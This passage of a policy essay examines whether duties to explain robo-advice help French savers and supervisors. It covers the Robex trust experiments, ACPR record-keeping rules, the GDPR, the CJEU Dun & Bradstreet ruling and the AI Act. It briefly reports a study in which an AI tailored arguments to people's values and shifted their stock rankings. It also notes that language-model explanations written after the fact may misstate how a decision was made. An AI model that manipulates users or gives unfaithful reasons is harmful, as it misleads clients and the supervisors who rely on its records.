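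Trust ratings are also no substitute for testing people's decisions. Robex's dialogic format raised trust but produced no reliable gain in judgement. In *Annie, Are You Okay?* (Rahman, Cowan and Desai, 2026), 240 people ranked three stocks, discussed them with an AI and ranked them again. When the AI fitted its arguments to a participant's circumstances and values, 59% reconsidered their ranking, compared with 35% otherwise, and rankings moved towards the one the AI was promoting. But participants didn't rate the personalised AI as detectably more trustworthy or correct.

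Experiments that measure appropriate reliance directly have had mixed results. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, Raees and Papangelis (2026) reviewed 22 of them, most with novices. The experiments covered explanations and other ways of helping people use AI advice. They counted seven with a positive effect, five with a negative effect and six with no clear effect.

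## What the results mean for legal duties to explain

In her March 2023 slides, Bertrand listed the three aims of the French duty twice: helping clients understand, helping them calibrate their trust, and making distributors answer for their advice. In the second list, shown after the Robex results, she added question marks to the first two aims but not the third.

The results count most against the aim of calibrated trust, because conversational explanations raised trust without reliably improving judgement. They count less against the aim of understanding, because the experiment could have missed a modest gain. In its account of the seminar, Télécom Paris called the explanations counterproductive to the purpose of the rules. That seems fair for the conversational format but too strong for the charts, where there is less evidence of harm.

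The experiment did not test whether explanations help hold firms accountable. Nobody used Robex's explanations to inspect a firm, so the case for requiring explanations for that purpose has to rest on other evidence.

### A record for the supervisor

Distributors must be able to show that they kept the information they collected and that they gave the client both the advice and the reasons for it. They must keep these records for the life of the contract and then until the time limit for legal claims has passed. These rules are in the ACPR's *Recommandation 2024-R-03 du 21 novembre 2024* (2024), which the authority first issued as *Recommandation 2024-R-02 du 21 novembre 2024*. If our saver complains in ten years that the contract never suited her, a document should show what she told the program and why it proposed that contract.

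A supervisor can also compare many such documents. Suppose the ACPR asks a robo-advisor for 500 client files. Forty clients said they needed their money within three years, and twelve of them received a contract with only 30% in the euro fund. Each of the twelve files includes a paragraph explaining that the contract fits a "balanced" profile. These clients are unlikely to notice a problem, because each sees only one file. The supervisor can compare the twelve files with the other twenty-eight and ask the firm to explain the difference.

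Robo-advisors use short, structured questionnaires partly because these produce documents that supervisors can check against the firm's stated procedure, according to Gamba, Romero and Schoenebeck (2026) in *Agentic AI*. Gamba and colleagues also summarise audits of commercial platforms in the US and Europe from about 2018 to 2020. In these audits, some questions had no observable effect on the client's risk category, and platforms that gave a client the same risk label could recommend substantially different portfolios. A client could hardly discover either problem from the explanation she receives.

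A record of reasons is useful only if it is accurate. *Auditable by Construction* (2026), which concerns AI-generated financial analysis, proposes the sensible test that a reviewer must be able to determine which evidence supported a conclusion and why the system selected it. With fixed rules like Robex's, a supervisor can rerun the calculation and compare it with the written reasons. If a language model writes the reasons afterwards, the text may read well but have little to do with how the program chose the contract. Barot (2024), in *Predicting without explaining, or when algorithmic opacity muddies the waters*, describes a medical model that diagnosed accurately but often misread the images and supported correct answers with flawed reasoning. A robo-advisor with the same fault would leave misleading reasons in the firm's records.

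### Why an expert can use what a novice cannot

The Télécom Paris team studied supervisors directly in another field, anti-money laundering. Banks mostly use fixed rules to flag suspicious transactions, and more than 90% of the alerts can be false alarms, according to *Explainable artificial intelligence for anti-money laundering*, the French research agency ANR's page on the project behind the study. AI could sort the alerts better or find cases the rules miss, but a bank that uses it must be able to show a supervisor that it still meets its legal obligations.

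Bertrand, Eagan and colleagues (2024), in *AI is Entering Regulated Territory*, held workshops with 13 supervisors and 6 banking professionals, who worked through scenarios in which a bank used AI for this purpose. The researchers used the workshops to describe how supervisors carry out audits. They combined this with an analysis of the compliance rules to find the obligations that conflict with an opaque model, then set out seven needs that supervisors have for "model justifiability".

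Justifying a model roughly means giving a supervisor good grounds for accepting the bank's use of it. An explanation of how the model reached an output is one piece of evidence for that, and Bertrand and colleagues discuss when such evidence is reliable enough to support a justification. Robex's explanations, by contrast, were supposed to be sufficient for a client making a decision on her own.

The kind of explanation can be the same in both cases. *Exploring Explainable AI in the Financial Sector* (2021), which reports the views of banks and supervisory authorities, describes an anti-money-laundering system that gives investigators feature-based explanations, like Robex's. The system uses SHAP, a technique that estimates how much each input contributed to a result. But the banks train people to work with the model's output, an analyst checks it against many other sources, and separate staff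 assess its quality. A supervisor decides case by case whether an explanation is sufficient, and can ask for another if it isn't.

Our saver, by contrast, hasn't seen other clients' files and doesn't know how much risk suits her investment horizon. If the explanation is poor, she can only accept the contract, refuse it or leave the site.

The workshops collected the needs of a small group of experts but didn't measure how well those experts performed, so they don't show that supervisors with explanations catch more faulty models. Experts can also defer to a machine too readily. The ANR project planned an experiment on how well different explanation techniques work for regulators auditing algorithmic decisions, which would address the question more directly. Supervision should also have to pass the test that Maxwell recommended at the March 2023 seminar. According to Télécom Paris, he advised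 separating the purposes of human control and testing how well the human and the machine perform together for each one.

### Advice a client can refuse, and decisions she cannot

*Questioning the ability of feature-based explanations to empower non-experts* extends its result to other important recommender systems for which the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) may require similar explanations. MiFID II, the EU directive on markets in financial instruments, is a closer parallel. It requires a firm that advises a non-professional client to explain how its recommendation suits her investment term, knowledge, attitude to risk and capacity for loss. Vilone, Sovrano and Lognoul (2024), in *On the Explainability of Financial Robo-Advice Systems*, point out that the firm remains responsible for assessing suitability when a program gives the advice. The client is in almost the same position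 as participants in the Robex experiment, so the results should largely apply to her.

Data protection law is less directly relevant. Article 22 of the GDPR gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. This right has exceptions, such as when a person has explicitly consented, but she can then demand human intervention and contest the decision. Article 15(1)(h) entitles her to meaningful information about the logic involved in such a decision, as well as its significance and expected consequences for her.

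In February 2025, the EU Court of Justice (CJEU) ruled in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22) on what this information must convey. A mobile phone operator had refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. According to the court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the company must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that the customer can understand which of her data it used and how. Handing over an algorithm is not enough. It may be appropriate to tell her how far different data would have changed the result. If the company believes the information contains trade secrets, it must give the disputed material to the supervisory authority or a court, which decides how much she may see.

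The judgment recommends information similar to what Robex's charts showed. Neither the static nor the mutable chart reliably helped people judge the advice, although they served a different purpose.

Article 22 probably doesn't apply to ordinary robo-advice, because the proposal takes effect only if the client accepts it. In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the Court held that a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on it. This reasoning is harder to apply to clients who accept whatever a robo-advisor proposes, because the person relying on the output is also the person the rule protects, and she is free to ignore it. The article would more easily cover a robo-advisor that refused to offer someone any contract.

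The EU's AI Act is even less likely to help our saver. Article 86 gives people a right to a clear and meaningful explanation of an AI system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements. It applies when an organisation bases the decision on a system from the Act's list of high-risk uses, and the decision has a legal or similarly significant effect that the person considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights. The list includes credit scoring, as well as risk assessment and pricing in life and health insurance. The insurance entry concerns the risk an insurer takes on and the price it charges, whereas a robo-advisor works out which savings contract suits the client, even if that contract is *assurance-vie*. A program that only follows rules written by people may not count as AI under the Act.

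People may also have trouble relying on Article 86 before December 2027. The Act's general start date was 2 August 2026, but an amendment in force since July 2026 postponed the duties for the listed high-risk systems to 2 December 2027, as *The National Law Review* reported. Article 86 is in a different chapter from those duties, but it depends on the same list.

Someone who has been given a low score by a credit agency is in a different position from our saver. She needs grounds to challenge a decision, while the saver has to work out within minutes whether a contract is a good one. She can recognise some grounds, such as a wrong income or another person's debt, without financial knowledge. She can also have an expert read the explanation, such as a lawyer or a data protection authority. And because she has lost something, she has more reason to read it than someone who has just received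 an offer.

Other parts of the pessimistic result do carry over. In the FCA's credit experiment, feature-based explanations made people worse at noticing flaws in an algorithm's logic. A conversational explanation might also persuade people to accept a refusal they should object to, although the Robex experiment did not test this. The results are therefore evidence against the idea that an explanation alone lets laypeople judge an algorithm's reasoning, but much weaker evidence against a right that helps them correct their data or prepare a complaint.

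### What could protect clients better

One response is to keep explaining but to test explanations on their readers first. Maxwell and the computer scientist Bruno Dumas proposed this in *Meaningful XAI Based on User-Centric Design Methodology* (2023), a report for the think tank Centre on Regulation in Europe (CERRE) that appeared a month after the Robex paper. They observe that complying with the GDPR's transparency rules can become box-ticking, disconnected from how people think. In their method, the designer first identifies the explanation's purpose, who will read it and in what situation they will use it, then develops it with such readers and measures whether it is meaningful to them.

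For a robo-advisor, this would probably lead to two documents: a short one to help the client decide whether to sign, and a record of the full calculation and the client's answers for the supervisor, who may need it years later. A single paragraph written for both may be too technical for the client and too vague for the supervisor.

The measures must be chosen carefully, however. CERRE lists explanation quality, user satisfaction, user trust and user understanding. The conversational version of Robex would have scored well on trust, so a designer who measured only trust would have chosen the format that most worried the researchers. A test for robo-advice has to include bad advice and count how often people reject it. A firm can't deliberately give real clients bad advice, so it would have to use simulations, and measuring a moderate effect would take thousands of participants, which is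 a lot for a small robo-advisor. The ACPR or an industry body could test a few standard formats once and let firms use the ones that work.

Vilone and colleagues offer an easier check. They used MiFID II to derive seven questions that an explanation must answer, invented three investors, and examined whether the advice of two language models, Gemini 1.0 Pro and ChatGPT 4, answered them. This can reveal missing content, but an explanation could answer all seven questions and still leave its reader unable to tell good advice from bad.

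People may learn more from examples of an algorithm's successes and failures than from explanations. Barot describes work by Mozannar and colleagues (2022), who showed people selected cases in which a system was right or wrong, with high or uncertain confidence. Afterwards they were better at deciding when to leave a question to the system. This training suits people who use the same system every day, such as an insurer's staff. Our saver may use a robo-advisor only once in her life, so it would be asking a lot to have her practise on a dozen examples first.

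Layered disclosure requires less effort from the client. Jonaityte (2026), in *Transparency Features in Robo-Advice*, recommends "calibrated transparency", in which clients first see a little plain information, can open more if they want it, and have access to meaningful human support. A client would first see the warning that she could lose money, and could then click to see how much each answer counted. One of the seven studies on which Jonaityte relies found that summary figures on an algorithm's accuracy could raise trust without making people take less advice, while a detailed presentation increased mental effort and reduced advice-taking. But this shows only that format changes how much advice people take. Jonaityte proposes testing whether layering would help less knowledgeable clients, but cites no study showing that it does. According to Vilone and colleagues, European guidelines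 already include a similar approach, under which investment firms should emphasise the most relevant information, for instance in pop-up boxes, and let clients open further details.

A human adviser can ask our saver what she wants the money for, and may notice that she has misunderstood what a unit-linked fund is. But human involvement can also reassure people without improving the result. Jonaityte reports an experiment by Sele and Chugunova in which adding a human to an automated decision process made people more willing to use the recommendations but made decisions less accurate. The human in that experiment took part in the decision, whereas an adviser would talk to the client, so the experiment suggests a risk with advisers but doesn't establish it. An adviser who merely repeats the program's proposal in a friendly voice could have the same effect as Robex's text messages.

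The remaining response is to rely less on the client's judgement and more on the quality of the advice. An invented example shows why this is attractive. Suppose a robo-advisor gives bad advice to 25% of its clients and 80% of them accept it, so that 20% of all clients end up with an unsuitable contract. An explanation that lowered acceptance of bad advice to 60% would reduce this to 15%. If the firm instead cut bad advice to 10% of clients, and acceptance stayed at 80%, only 8% would end up with an unsuitable contract. To match that, an explanation would have to lower acceptance of bad advice to 32%. No explanation in the Robex experiment showed an effect close to that size.

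Robo-advice seems to have room for improvement. Vilone and colleagues cite a study by Scherer and colleagues that collected 243,000 pairs of investor profiles and recommended portfolios from 16 German robo-advisors. The advice was only loosely tailored to the investors and largely ignored relevant variables. An outsider with bulk data can find this kind of defect, but a client who sees only her own data can't.

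French rules already contain several safeguards of this kind. The ACPR recommends that distributors identify clearly inconsistent answers, such as a long investment horizon combined with a need for cash soon, and use automatic prompts when they collect answers remotely. They should avoid overstating a client's risk profile, and should consider her ability to bear losses and her readily available savings. Before giving advice, they should check that she belongs to the group for which the insurer designed the product. If nothing happens on a life insurance contract for four years, or two if the distributor gave a personalised recommendation, the distributor should contact the client to check that the contract still suits her. The recommendation has applied since 31 December 2025 (ACPR, 2024). The EU's pending Retail Investment Strategy would also change suitability assessments.

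This approach depends on firms following the rules and supervisors checking that they do. The ACPR and the French markets authority, the AMF, examined the market between 2023 and 2025, partly through visits to distributors and mystery shopping. They found that a significant proportion of the advice processes they observed did not comply with the rules on clients' sustainability preferences, according to AFG's *Mise en œuvre des préférences de durabilité sous DDA et MiFID II* (2025). Those rules are a narrow part of the duty to advise, but the findings show that supervisors can detect failures and that rules alone don't ensure compliance.

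### The case for keeping the duty

Written reasons cost firms little once a program can generate them. They also discipline the firm, because a distributor that must explain how each contract fits the client's needs has to have some basis for the explanation. A supervisor can then hold the firm to what it wrote. Abolishing the duty because clients learn little from the reasons would remove evidence that later protects them.

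The experiments don't justify abolishing the duty to explain advice to clients either. They don't rule out a modest benefit, and some people will read the reasons carefully even if the average participant in a paid survey gains nothing. One can also argue, whatever the results, that a person about to commit her savings on someone's advice is entitled to ask for the reasons, whether or not she can assess them. Dropping the requirement only for robo-advisors would also be odd, since human advisers would still have to explain their advice.

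The serious objection to a duty to explain is that an explanation may make bad advice more convincing. The objection applies mainly to how a firm presents its reasons, and a plain statement in the client's file is as useful to the supervisor as a chat. French law already requires the information to be clear and not misleading, so the ACPR could ask a firm that prefers a chat to show that the chat doesn't lead more clients to accept unsuitable contracts.
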